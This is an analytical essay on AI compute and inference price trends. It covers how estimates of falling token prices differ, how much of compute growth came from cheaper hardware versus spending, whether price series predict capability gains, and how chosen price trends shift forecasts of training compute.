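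| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | How many times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues, token price | Launch prices of leading models | 24.5% | 1.3 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, with Epoch AI's scores | Same, divided by ECI | about 30% | 1.4 |
| Zhu | Posted token prices at equal capability | 40% | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Marketplace prices at equal capability | about 70% | 3.3 |
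| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | 80–90% | 5–10 |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, with longer answers | 94% | 16 |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score | 89–99.9% | 9–900 |

Most of the spread in estimates comes from whether they track the price of frontier models or the lowest price of a fixed level of capability. Suppose a flagship costs $10 this year, and next year its better successor also costs $10 while a new small model matches the old flagship for $1. A customer who always buys the flagship sees no change in price, while one who only needs the old level of performance saves 90%. Gundlach and colleagues found in a single dataset that the cost of running a benchmark fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year at a fixed score, but rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year for whichever model held the record.

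Prices also fall much faster at high levels of performance. The price of a score in the top range of GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for a score in the bottom range. One likely reason is that the first model to reach a new level is usually expensive, and cheaper ones soon follow. An index that keeps adding new tiers, as Korinek and McKelvey's does, will include many of these early drops.

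When models use more tokens per task, the price per token falls faster than the price per completed task. This is why Korinek and McKelvey find a 35-fold fall per token but a 16-fold fall per task. Zhu also tried to estimate a price per task but couldn't establish whether it had fallen, because the token counts all came from the summer of 2026. Zhu cites a newer Epoch AI study that tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, including through different reasoning settings, and finds that the price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

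Weights can matter as much as the choice of unit. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu's index fell about 86% a year with equal weights and about 95% when weighted by tokens used. This suggests that customers moved towards the models that had become good value, though the sample covers one marketplace and one year. Bontadini and colleagues use weights to stop expensive launches from dominating the trend, and these weights don't reflect how much anyone bought.

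Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall measurably between January and July 2026. A forecaster who extrapolates from 2024 and 2025 therefore assumes that this pause was temporary.

### The circularity objection

The price of finishing a task, $P$, combines several quantities:

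$$P = \frac{m \times r \times F}{u}$$

Here $r$ is the cost of a peak operation, $u$ is utilisation, $F$ is the number of operations the task takes, and $m$ is the ratio of the selling price to the computing cost. Better algorithms reduce $F$, so a forecaster who treats a fall in $P$ as cheaper computing will count algorithmic progress twice.

The error grows quickly. Suppose hardware gets 1.4 times better per dollar each year, algorithms get 3 times better, and shrinking profit margins bring the total fall in $P$ to a factor of 5. A fixed budget then buys $1.4 \times 3 = 4.2$ times as much effective compute after a year. A forecaster who mistakes the factor of 5 for the hardware trend and multiplies it by algorithmic progress gets $5 \times 3 = 15$, which is 3.6 times too high after one year and about 45 times too high after three.

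Dividing by a capability score makes the circularity worse. If token prices never changed, Bontadini and colleagues' index would fall exactly as fast as ECI scores rose. It would then seem to predict capability perfectly, but only because changes in capability would be all that moved it. Bontadini and colleagues treat the falling price as a sign of rising productivity among AI producers, not as a separate cause of what happens next.

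Indices with fixed tiers avoid dividing by the score, but a level of performance has no price until some model reaches it. The falling cost of GPT-4's abilities doesn't show when a much more capable model will arrive. It can even be misleading, since the cost of record performance was rising while the cost of older performance fell.

Cheaper output does help to produce better models in one way, because a lab that can generate attempts for reinforcement learning more cheaply can train more on the same budget. But the lab pays its own computing cost for those attempts, not the price it charges customers, and it usually needs them from its newest model rather than the cheapest model that matches last year's flagship.

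### Adoption and real output

The objection doesn't apply to someone who wants to know when businesses will use AI. The price should then reflect everything that makes AI cheaper, because a business compares the total cost with that of the alternative. Suppose a person does a task for $50 and an AI system can do it equally well for $500. AI becomes cheaper after about 17 months if its price falls 5-fold a year, 10 months if it falls 16-fold a year, and six and a half years if it falls 30% a year. The business needs the price trend for the level of performance its task requires, so the launch prices of leading models could mislead it badly.

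A fixed-capability price is also the natural deflator for spending on AI services. Korinek and McKelvey combine the 94% yearly price fall they estimate with growth in spending, and find that the quality-adjusted output of US inference grew about 39-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Computing capacity only tripled each year, so output per unit of computing must have grown about 12-fold a year, far more than the threefold gain they assume for training. Some of the difference may be real, because small models improved quickly. But their method applies the price of the cheapest model in each tier to all inference spending, including spending by customers who never switched to it. It also assumes that profit margins stayed roughly constant. If margins shrank, part of the apparent gain in output was only a lower price for the same work.

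Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark gains may not translate into economic value. As an upper bound, they calculate that the improvement they measure would have added about 2 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed directly into final output. Bontadini and colleagues give a reason to expect much less. Using data from 12 countries up to 2019, they estimate that when one kind of input becomes cheaper, businesses use more of it, but not enough to raise its share of their costs. In most work, tasks that still need people limit how much a cheap input can add.

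The price trend may also change as AI starts to compete directly with workers. AI sellers now compete mostly with each other, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that once AI can replace much human labour, customers may compare its price with wages instead, and prices could fall more slowly or even rise. Adoption could then spread quickly while the measured price of AI output barely changed.

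## Which measure predicts AI progress

AI developers have more computing than they used to, partly because prices have fallen and partly because they have spent far more on it. A forecaster has to separate these two causes before asking whether any price predicts progress.

### How much of the growth came from cheaper computing

Korinek and McKelvey estimated spending on AI computing from projections of the electricity used by US AI data centers. They calculated how many chip-hours that electricity would power, given the mix of chips, and multiplied the hours by rental prices. By their estimate, spending rose 145% in 2024, from $36.9 billion to $90.5 billion. Capacity rose 212%, from 1.09 million to 3.41 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same speed. Capacity per dollar therefore rose 27% (3.12/2.45 = 1.27).

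Since capacity is spending multiplied by capacity per dollar, the contributions of the two add up in logarithms. The share due to cheaper computing in 2024 was

$$\frac{\ln 1.27}{\ln 3.12} \approx 0.21$$

Higher spending accounts for the other four-fifths. In 2025, spending rose 142% and capacity rose 214%, so capacity per dollar rose 30% and contributed 23% of the growth in capacity.

These shares depend on Korinek and McKelvey's simplifying assumption that the rent of each type of chip stays constant. Capacity per dollar therefore improves in their data only when the mix shifts towards newer chips. But the one-year rent of an H100 fell about 21% a year between early 2023 and October 2025. If every chip's rent had fallen that fast, spending would have grown only 94% in 2024, and cheaper computing would account for about 42% of the growth in capacity.

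*Trends in AI Supercomputers* provides a longer record. Its regressions cover 57 systems that opened between 2019 and March 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened. Speed grew 2.5-fold a year, and hardware cost, after inflation, grew 1.9-fold. Chips got 1.6 times faster each year, but the hardware cost per chip rose by about 19%, so performance per dollar improved by only 32% a year.

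The price part of that estimate is uncertain. xAI's Colossus, the leading system in 2025, cost about 35 times as much as Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, and was a little over 50 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore improved by only about 7% a year. But government buyers often get larger discounts, so Summit may have been unusually cheap.

The table also uses Epoch AI's quarterly data on spending and performance per dollar for chips sold, and the growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard for training runs.

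| What grew | Growth in computing | Growth in spending | Gain per dollar | Share due to cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computing in use, 2024 | 3.1-fold | 2.5-fold | 27% | 21% |
| US computing in use, 2025 | 3.1-fold | 2.4-fold | 30% | 23% |
| Leading supercomputers, per year, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 32% | 30% |
| Frontier training runs, per year since 2020 | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 43% | 22% |
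| AI chips sold worldwide, 2024 | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold | 23% | 15% |
| AI chips sold worldwide, 2025 | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 91% | 57% |

Most estimates attribute between 15% and 30% of the growth to cheaper computing, though they share much of their chip data. For chips sold in 2025, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, cheaper computing accounted for more than half of the growth. Korinek and McKelvey's 2025 figure is much lower, probably because they count all chips in use, including old ones, and value them at rental prices, which rise with a chip's speed. Whether price or spending mattered more in 2025 therefore depends on whether the buyer owned or rented the chips.

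The split between price and spending is only accounting, and the causal effect of price could be larger than its share. If labs buy 2% more computing when the price falls 1%, the lower price also causes some of the growth in spending, and price's share of the growth in computing doubles. The effect could also be smaller, because the growth in spending paid for some of the research behind the better chips.

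### A model of five decades of progress

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) tried to explain AI progress since the 1970s with two inputs, computing and labour. To measure computing, they took US business investment in computers, adjusted it for general inflation and divided it by the cost of one FLOP/s, taken from a list on Wikipedia. They then added up the purchases over time to get the stock of computing capital in each year, $K_t$. For depreciation, they wrote off a share of the existing stock every year, and half that share of the year's new purchases. Nearly all the long-run growth in this stock came from the falling price of a FLOP/s, whereas in most estimates for the recent boom, higher spending contributed far more than falling prices.

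For labour, $L_t$, they counted Americans employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. They combined the two inputs in a Cobb-Douglas production function, the form economists most often use for this purpose:

$$Y_t = A_t\, K_t^{0.20}\, L_t^{0.80}$$

$Y_t$ is AI progress and $A_t$ is productivity. With a weight of 0.20, 1% more computing capital raises output by 0.2%. Douglas and Verstyuk based the weight on income shares rather than fitting it to the progress data. In a competitive market, each input's share of income equals its weight. Employees received about 80% of the value added by the US research and development industry in 2017, which leaves 20% for capital. Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the average level of $A_t$, separately for each measure of progress.

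They used six measures, including one they built, the Aggregate State of the Art (ASOTA) index. It draws on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset from Papers With Code, a website that recorded benchmark results. The index rises when models beat earlier records, and benchmarks with more entries count for more. It also keeps adding new benchmarks, so it doesn't stop rising when models master the old ones.

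| Measure of progress | Observations | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess engine ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| ASOTA index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling (Penn Treebank) | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 12 | 0.66 |

These are good fits for a model with so little freedom. The simplest argument for the model is that computing doubled about every two years while papers and patents doubled every ten. If computing has a weight of 0.20 and doubles every two years, output doubles every 2/0.2 = 10 years. But this assumes that the number of researchers doesn't grow. If it also grew 3% a year, output would double in about seven and a half years.

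The model is much worse at predicting the growth rate of benchmark results, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect the cause is their assumption that AI always used the same fraction of the country's computing. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, so AI's share of computing probably rose too. But if that share also rose sixfold in that time, the predicted doubling time would fall only to about seven years.

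They also point out that the computing used to train milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022, and that putting this rate into the model would fit the benchmarks better, giving a doubling time of exactly 2.5 years. Raising the weight on computing to between 0.6 and 0.7 instead would fit nearly as well, and the data can't show which change is right, though the higher weight might be more realistic for a modern lab that spends more on chips than on salaries.

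The study also uses only one computing price, so it doesn't test one against another. The low weight would make such a test difficult. Replacing 41% annual growth in operations per dollar with 49% changes the predicted growth of output by about one percentage point a year. Switching between the official computer price index and Epoch AI's trend would change it by only about nine points, and a different weight or productivity trend could easily offset that.

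### Why rising trends fit each other

Any two series that grow steadily will seem closely related. If one grows 40% a year and another 10%, a regression in logarithms will show the second rising by about 0.28% for every 1% rise in the first, and it will fit well even if the two are unrelated. Computing per dollar, AI spending, the number of AI papers and benchmark scores have all risen for years, so any of them could appear to predict the others.

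Changes in growth rates provide a better test. If cheaper computing drives progress, capability should improve faster after prices start falling faster, and more slowly after they level off. Steady trends in price and capability don't count as evidence in this test.

Douglas and Verstyuk say that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding in 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, don't stand out as exceptions to their model. But their data before 2000 have only one point per decade, so the data could hardly show a six-year slump like the first.

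Even when chip prices rise as AI progress speeds up, the higher prices may not be causing the faster progress. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a cycle in which investment led to better infrastructure, which led to more capable AI, more users and more investment. Better models can therefore raise demand for chips and push up their price.

### The speed-up of 2024

AI capability began to improve faster in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 127.6 in April 2024, then jumped to 136.6 in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI links the faster growth to the first reasoning models, though one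 of its earlier analyses dated the change to April 2024.

The next table splits the period at the earlier date and compares ECI growth with growth in the chip market, again calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data.

| Growth per year | Early 2023 to early 2024 | Early 2024 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | 1 point | 16 points |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold | 3% | 67% |
| Spending on AI chips | 490% | 76% |
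| Total performance of chips sold | 510% | 190% |

Chip price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, so it is a poor explanation for a speed-up at either date. Spending fits the timing better. The total performance of chips sold each quarter rose sixfold in the year to early 2024, almost entirely because buyers spent more.

This is only one episode, and the early ECI scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score is 120.8 to 130.1, so the true rise between March 2023 and April 2024 could have been several points larger or smaller.

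Allowing for delays does little to strengthen the explanation based on prices. Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, and some take months to start work. H100s already accounted for most spending on new chips in the second quarter of 2023, but in the data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* they passed half of installed performance only by July 2024. If prices affect capability about a year later, the relevant change for 2024 is the move from the A100 to the H100, which offered about 27% more performance per dollar. That is less than a typical year's improvement, so it can hardly explain why capability growth more than doubled.

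The Blackwell chips came too late to have caused the change. If their arrival had a large and fairly quick effect, ECI growth should have sped up again during 2025. Epoch AI instead describes the reasoning-era trend as linear.

### Reasoning and better methods

A change in training methods explains the timing better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The data fit best when reasoning models had their own straight trend line, which began with a one-time jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no speed-up. Models had only five attempts at each of these tasks and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement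 learning on this kind of work.

Cheaper chips should help with many kinds of tasks, but the measured speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. However, developers used more reinforcement learning at the same time as models used more computing to answer each question, and cheaper computing makes both easier to afford.

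AI models can become much more capable without a bigger pretraining run, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, mostly because of reinforcement learning. (Epoch AI's ECI table gives 147 and 129.) GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 only 138, though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing. Even an accurate price of computing would not have predicted that GPT-5 would score higher.

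Reasoning doesn't fully explain the faster progress in 2024, because models without it also began improving faster. The best score among these models rose by 10 points between April 2024 and February 2025, after rising by just over 1 point in the previous 13 months. The large purchases of H100s in 2023 may have contributed to the speedup.

Labs also sped up at different times. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. The ECI scores support this. Anthropic's best model gained about 12 points a year between July 2023 and August 2025, then about 21 points a year until June 2026. Chip prices are roughly the same for everyone, so they can't easily explain two accelerations more than a year apart. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic began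 large-scale reasoning training later.

Falling computing prices account for an even smaller share of growth when better algorithms are counted. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US training output, adjusted for algorithmic progress, grew about 8.8-fold in 2024. On a logarithmic scale, about 48% of that growth came from algorithms, 41% from higher spending and only 11% from cheaper computing. The split for 2025 is almost identical.

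Forecasters shouldn't treat these three causes as independent, though. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In a made-up example, a new model design saves 10% at $10^{20}$ operations but is four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A lab that could afford only the smaller run would see little benefit. If cheaper computing made the larger run affordable, the design would become worthwhile, but a standard breakdown would count the gain as algorithmic progress.

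### The break of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss (the error in predicting unseen text) of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). These figures can be compared with prices over a more recent period. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so it should reflect computing and pretraining methods more directly than the ECI does.

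METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The one-year rent of an H100 rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, just when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve rapidly, so falling rents can't explain the improvement. Rents probably rose because useful AI agents increased demand for chips, and OpenAI probably trained its new models on capacity it had arranged earlier. In a simple regression on these months, more expensive computing would misleadingly appear to speed up AI progress.

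Operations per dollar fit better if the delay is about a year. Chips sold in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024, and the faster fall in loss began in early 2026. But this delay was chosen after the result was known. A one-year delay also implies that the benefit from cheaper chips should have begun to fade in late 2026, because performance per dollar grew only about 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025. Future loss figures could weaken the explanation, although continued growth in spending might hide the effect.

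Another explanation has little to do with prices. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, using the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. On this account, the date of the break depended mainly on when one company fixed its training process. gw presents this as the leading explanation rather than as established fact. It fits OpenAI's history well, but it would be less convincing if other labs' losses changed pace at the same time.

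Measurement error could also explain part of the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports concerns that the test sample is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort comparisons between earlier and later models. That change came almost two years before the break, so it is more likely to have distorted the earlier trend than to have created the recent one.

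Measured progress also depends heavily on the choice of capability measure. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, their ECI score rose from 126 to 153. The ECI changed pace in 2024 and pretraining loss in 2026, so a price series that predicts one of these changes well would probably miss the other.

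### Relating capability directly to computing

The controlled experiments behind scaling laws leave little doubt that more computing improves models. Douglas and Verstyuk cite studies in which performance rises in proportion to computing raised to a power between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the task and the type of model. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much computing improves performance by about 26%.

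Douglas and Verstyuk regard the similarity between these exponents and their own weight of 0.20 as further support for their model. It isn't strong support because, as they acknowledge, the exponents describe one type of model on one task, whereas their weight describes a whole field in which researchers keep inventing new methods.

Models that labs have released are harder to learn from, because data, methods and computing all change from one model to the next. Ivanov's recent study of such models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, uses pretraining loss instead of computing. It estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether the study measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

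If the estimate is right, about half of recent open-weight progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining. Cheaper chips can't explain all of the other half, because pretraining also improves through better data, better algorithms and larger budgets. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. OpenAI's record suggests that pretraining's share of progress can change a lot, from almost nothing for three years to a great deal afterward.

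### The missing test

To find out which price predicts progress best, someone would have to compare all the main series using the same measure of capability. The candidates would include operations per dollar, bandwidth per dollar, the official computer index, rents and the price of AI output. A simple version of the test would estimate

$$\Delta E_{t+h} = a + b\,\Delta \ln S_t - c\,\Delta \ln p_t + \varepsilon_t$$

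$\Delta E_{t+h}$ is the change in the ECI frontier over a period that begins $h$ months after the changes in spending and price. $S_t$ is spending on computing, $p_t$ is one of the candidate prices, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error term. Using changes instead of levels removes the shared upward trend.

The equation can also help identify a good deflator. The quantity of computing bought is $S_t/p_t$. If only that quantity matters, a 10% fall in price should have about the same effect as an 11% rise in spending, because either one buys 11% more computing, so the estimates of $b$ and $c$ should be equal. If $c$ is close to zero, or negative as the early-2026 rents would suggest, the price series probably measures something else.

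The equation should predict data it wasn't fitted to, as well as fit past data. Epoch AI tested eight curves this way, though none included prices. It fitted each curve to the data available up to a certain date, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. A price series would be useful if adding it to the best of those curves reduced the error. The curve with the price series should also predict better than a version that includes spending but no price.

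The main obstacle is the shortage of data. Epoch AI's chip series has only 12 quarters and one large jump in price-performance. Researchers who tried six prices with five different delays would run 30 tests. If each test had a 5% chance of looking significant by accident and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 79%. Researchers would need to choose the delays before looking at the results.

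Testing which measure predicts AI progress would also require the figures that were available at the time of each prediction, because Epoch AI has revised its estimates of chip prices and the official computer index also gets revised. Prices at fixed capability raise the circularity problem again, since an index that includes a new model's score can't fairly be used to predict that model's release.

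Comparing labs would be more useful than collecting rental prices more often, since even weekly rents would cover only one shortage. Two labs that paid different prices in the same quarter would have had access to much the same published research, so differences in their later progress would be better evidence of the effect of price. The labs would need to disclose what they pay for computing and how much they use to train each model.

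## How the choice of measure changes forecasts

Suppose a lab spends a constant $1 billion a year on AI chips. At the end of 2025, that budget bought about as much peak speed as 88,000 H100s, based on Epoch AI's average performance per dollar. How much it will buy four years later depends on which price trend the forecaster extrapolates.

| Price trend | Unit | Growth per year | What a dollar buys after four years |
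|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, upper estimate | Peak bit-operations per second, average over chips sold | 66% | 7.6 times as much |
| Operations per dollar, central estimate | Same | 49% | 4.9 times |
| 16-bit operations per dollar | Peak 16-bit operations per second, all Nvidia data center models | 41% | 3.9 times |
| Operations per dollar, lower estimate | Peak bit-operations per second, average over chips sold | 36% | 3.4 times |
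| Whole servers (rough) | Peak speed per dollar of complete server | 21% | 2.1 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | Bytes per second between chip and memory, all Nvidia data center models | 8% | 1.35 times |
| Official index | Quality-adjusted bundle of business computers and peripherals | −5% | 0.8 times |

With Epoch AI's central estimate, the lab's $1 billion would buy the equivalent of about 440,000 H100s, with a range of 300,000 to 670,000. Epoch AI's rates are in constant dollars, while the others are in current dollars. In current dollars, its central figure would be 4.4 times instead of 4.9 times.

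The bandwidth row would be right only for a lab whose work depended entirely on moving data. Even then it may be slightly optimistic, because Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of only 5.6% a year for Nvidia's fastest chip of each year, or 1.24 times after four years. The official index measures the wrong goods for a forecast of training compute. Its row also assumes that prices keep rising as fast as they did in the year to early 2026. At the slower pace of 2022 to 2025, a dollar would buy about 3% less after four years instead of 18% less.

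A few months of rising rents don't belong in the table. At the pace of early 2026, an H100 would rent for about $50 an hour after four years, enough to pay for the chip in three weeks, and owners would add supply long before rents got that high. AI output prices don't belong there either, because they already include algorithmic progress.

Over four years, rising utilisation could change a forecast about as much as moving from the lower price estimate to the central one. Among 22 models with utilisation estimates, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Four years of 1.1-fold growth would add 46% to the operations performed. The sample is small, though, and utilisation can't rise above 100%.

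### When spending grows

Few leading labs have fixed budgets. If a lab's budget multiplies by $s$ each year and operations per dollar multiply by $p$, its computing multiplies by $s \times p$. Suppose a forecaster expects the lab to reach some amount of computing after $T$ years at a price trend of $p_0$. If the true trend is $p$, the lab gets there after

$$T' = T \times \frac{\ln s + \ln p_0}{\ln s + \ln p}$$

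The next table uses this formula to show how far the arrival date moves from a four-year forecast based on 49% growth. The last column uses the 3.5-fold yearly growth in the cost of frontier training runs.

| Growth in computing per dollar | Fixed budget | Budget doubles yearly | Budget grows 3.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 10 months earlier | 4 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
| 41% | 8 months later | 3 months later | 2 months later |
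| 36% | 14 months later | 4 months later | 3 months later |
| 21% (whole servers) | 4.4 years later | 11 months later | 7 months later |
| 8% (bandwidth) | 17 years later | 20 months later | 12 months later |
| −5% (official index) | never | 2.8 years later | 18 months later |

If the lab's budget grows quickly, the choice among Epoch AI's estimates hardly changes when the lab reaches a given amount of computing, though it affects the quantity at any given time as much as before. After four years, the lab would have about 740 times as much computing as at the start if computing per dollar grows 49% a year, and 510 times as much if it grows 36%. Because the lab's total computing grows about fivefold a year, it would close that gap in under three months.

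This result depends on the budget continuing to grow. At 3.5-fold a year, $1 billion becomes $150 billion after four years, which few companies could afford for a single purpose. If the budget grows that fast for two years and then stops growing, the delay at 36% growth is 14 months, the same as with a fixed budget, because only cheaper chips can then close the gap. The price trend therefore matters most in forecasts that extend past the point when spending stops growing.

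A forecaster can also extrapolate training compute directly, at fivefold a year, and use the price only to work out the cost. Starting from a run that costs $1 billion today, compute would grow 625-fold in four years. The larger run would cost $127 billion if operations per dollar grew 49% a year, $183 billion at 36% and $82 billion at 66%. The forecaster can then use the price measure to help estimate when the trend becomes unaffordable.

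Spending is usually harder to predict than price. In an older forecasting model, Epoch AI estimated that spending on large training runs had grown by between 26% and 151% a year. At those rates, spending would grow between 2.5-fold and 40-fold over four years, a far wider range than for operations per dollar. A later Epoch AI forecast of the number of large models varies investment between scenarios but uses the same hardware price-performance in all of them. This simplification is reasonable for the next few years, but it leaves out some of the uncertainty about what happens when investment levels off.

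A slowdown in computing could also slow capability growth considerably. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing, because spending on computing also drives algorithmic progress. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while computing grows 5.2-fold a year. If budgets then stopped growing, computing would grow only as fast as operations per dollar, and each doubling would take 21 months at 36% annual growth, 17 months at 49% and 13 months at 66%. Their model rules out runaway acceleration from better software alone, so it would underestimate capability growth if AI systems could speed up research without more computing.

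Price trends matter more to organisations with small, fixed budgets. Pilz and colleagues call the growing number of organisations that can afford a given level of performance the "access effect". A university with $1 million could afford today's $100 million training run after about 12 years at 49% annual growth, or 15 years at 36%. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the wait would be just over three years at either rate, with a difference of only about two months.

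### The fitting window

Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% applies to a trend fitted to all twelve quarters. Fitting the same kind of trend to only some of Epoch AI's published quarterly figures can give rates well outside that interval, as with the 19% and 83% rates in the table.

| Period used | Growth per year | What a dollar buys after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | 1.3 times as much |
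| 2023 and 2024 | 19% | 2.0 times |
| All three years | 49% | 4.9 times |
| 2024 and 2025 | 83% | 11 times |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | about 100% | 16 times |

A forecaster who fitted the trend at the end of 2024 would have expected less than half the gain that the full series implies. A year later, a forecaster who looked only at the latest two years would have expected more than twice the gain that the full series implies. Both would have extrapolated from only part of the cycle in which buyers move from one generation of chips to the next.

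The period used to measure growth should therefore cover several chip generations. The growth of 40% to 47% a year between the P100 and the GB300 is a better basis for a four-year forecast than the growth in either the flat period or the fast one, though it comes from only two chips.

The timing of new generations still matters. If each new generation doubles performance per dollar and buyers switch every two years, a dollar buys four times as much computing after four years. If the second switch happens just after the forecast ends, a dollar buys only twice as much. A forecast that assumes smooth growth of 41% a year leaves out this risk, which is large when forecasting a particular year but small over decades.

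### Ceilings on price-performance

No exponential trend in hardware can continue forever. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, includes a ceiling on hardware efficiency $H$, the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform. By default, $H$ starts at $10^{18}$ and can't exceed $10^{23}$. Its growth slows as it approaches the ceiling:

$$\text{growth} = \text{unconstrained growth} \times \frac{\log H^{\max} - \log H}{\log H^{\max} - \log H_0}$$

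where $H_0$ is the starting value. Hardware that has covered half the distance, counted in factors of ten, improves half as fast as it would without a ceiling.

This rule makes little difference to the 49% trend at first. After four years, a dollar buys 4.9 times as much without a ceiling, 4.4 times as much with the default ceiling and 4.2 times as much with the lowest ceiling in GATE's range, $10^{21}$. The difference is much larger after 20 years, when a dollar buys about 2,900 times as much without a ceiling, 320 times as much with the default ceiling and 110 times as much with the lowest one.

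Epoch AI derives the default from limits on how many operations present-day chip technology could perform per joule. It multiplies $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule by the $3.6 \times 10^{8}$ joules that a dollar would buy if electricity cost one cent per kilowatt-hour, then spreads the total over ten years of use.

The calculation mixes number formats. The energy limit is for 4-bit operations, while the starting value is based on an H100's speed at 16 bits. Epoch AI puts the 16-bit energy limit at $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per joule, which would lower the ceiling to about $10^{22}$. That ceiling is within GATE's range of $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$, so the mismatch doesn't invalidate the model. But anyone using the default should probably treat part of the distance to the ceiling as the result of the change in precision.

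GATE also has an economic limit. The cost of new computing capacity rises steeply when the economy tries to add it quickly, because factories and equipment take years to build. If new capacity each year is a fraction $u$ of the existing stock, the average cost of a unit of new capacity, relative to its basic price, is

$$\frac{(1 + 2u)^4 - 1}{8u}$$

with the default settings. Adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the basic price per unit, and adding the whole stock again costs ten times.

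These costs look too high to fit the recent boom. The total performance of AI chips sold more than tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the H100's price fell. Nvidia's profit margins may partly reflect scarcity, but even a 75% margin makes the price only four times the production cost. The 2026 memory shortage is better evidence that fast growth can raise costs, so a forecaster can't assume that a much larger budget will buy chips at today's price.

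### How forecasting models use these prices

In Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast, the predicted date of transformative AI depends directly on the price of computing. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system, then projected when a developer could afford that much. The main settings assumed that the price of an operation would halve every 2.5 years, with a ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations per dollar. They also assumed that spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's GDP.

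With those settings, cheaper hardware supplies about 44% of the growth in training compute while spending is rising, and about 90% once spending can grow only with GDP. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the group's own model and compares it with earlier ones, gives the median forecast as 2050. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, it falls about 1,000-fold between 2025 and 2050. At Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.7 years, it would fall that far by 2042, eight years sooner. The forecast would move by less than eight years, because it also depends on spending and algorithms.

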